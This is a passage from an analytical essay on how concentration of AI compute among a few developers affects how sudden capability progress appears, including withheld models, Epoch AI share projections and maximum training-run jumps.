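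The followers need far less compute than the leaders did to reach the same capability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a seventh as much compute to train, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If methods keep spreading this fast, a company could hold most of the world's chips and still be less than a year ahead in capability.

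### Models held back from release

When a company keeps its best models to itself, how sudden its progress looks from outside depends on its competitors. Suppose a developer improves its models by 14 points a year but releases nothing for twelve months. Its next release would raise the best public score by 14 points if it has no competitors, but by only about 2 if competitors two months behind have kept releasing their models. Concentration therefore affects how sudden progress looks from outside more than it affects progress itself.

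Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how a model with few users can have a sudden effect. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own and that partner organizations were already using it to find and fix them before a public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model appeared.

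Mythos probably caused much of the rise, but the size of the rise does not measure how much better the model was. Organizations usually fix flaws before disclosing them, so flaws found over several months could have become public together. Organizations may also have used other AI tools to find them. The ECI, a broader measure, shows no matching leap. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June, scored 161.0, about the same as GPT-5.5 Pro in April.

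Yudkowsky expects more developers to hold models back. A company may have a system whose abilities are alarming but not yet good enough for anything decisive, so demonstrating it would bring unwelcome attention and little benefit. He also expects research prototypes to be far ahead of the products on sale. But a developer that withholds a model gives up the revenue that pays for its chips and risks losing customers to whoever releases next. These losses would be much smaller for a developer with one distant competitor.

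### When two developers hold most of the compute

In Epoch AI's illustration of how quickly compute could become concentrated, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's stock and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84 percent after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 80. The table assumes the two companies are equal in size. The third column shows how many times larger one company would become if it took over all the world's AI compute, and the last column converts that multiple into months of growth at fourfold a year.

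| Years from now | Share of the two together | Largest possible multiple for one | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10 | 20 months |
| 1 | 27% | 7.5 | 17 months |
| 2 | 36% | 5.6 | 15 months |
| 3 | 47% | 4.2 | 12 months |
| 4 | 63% | 3.2 | 10 months |
| 5 | 84% | 2.4 | 7 months |

Each year of this growth reduces the largest influx a company could get from outside by about two and a half months of growth. The compute left for everyone else would keep growing for most of the period, but it would shrink relative to the leaders'. After a little more than five and a half years, the two companies would need more chips than exist, so their growth would have to slow to the world's rate. If all five leading developers quadrupled their compute every year, starting from their 38 to 51 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, they would reach that point in two to three and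 a half years.

Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, and the growth rates may not last. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop when the spare compute runs out, because companies would keep buying chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers can do a lot with a fixed stock of chips.

Concentration also lets a single company commit more of the world's compute to one training run. GPT-4.5 probably used between a tenth and a quarter of OpenAI's chips. A developer that allocates its chips similarly could make its largest run four to ten times bigger by using all of them, whatever its share of the world's compute. But after five years of the growth in the illustration, one company's management could order a run that used 42 percent of the world's compute. At the end of 2025, a run using that share would have required an agreement among roughly all five leading developers.

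If a company with 10 percent of the world's compute acquired all the rest and put everything into one training run, its largest run would grow 40- to 100-fold. For a company with 42 percent, the increase would be only 9- to 24-fold. The difference is smaller when measured in years of normal growth in training compute, because the company's growth would have slowed from fourfold to threefold a year by the time it held 42 percent. The jump would equal about 2.7 to 3.3 years of growth at 10 percent and about 2 to 2.9 years at 42 percent. Concentration therefore makes the largest possible jump only slightly smaller, and it reduces the number of people who have to agree to one.

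When two companies dominate the market, the failure of one could also cause a sudden influx of compute to the other. If two companies of equal size held most of the world's compute and one could no longer pay its rent, few others could afford its chips. The survivor might double its stock within months, an increase that takes half a year when compute grows fourfold annually. A government that wanted to gather most of this compute into a national project would also have to take over only two companies.

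Putting every chip into one run would still leave customers without service for months. A company with one competitor would risk losing those customers for good, but a monopoly's customers would have nowhere else to go.
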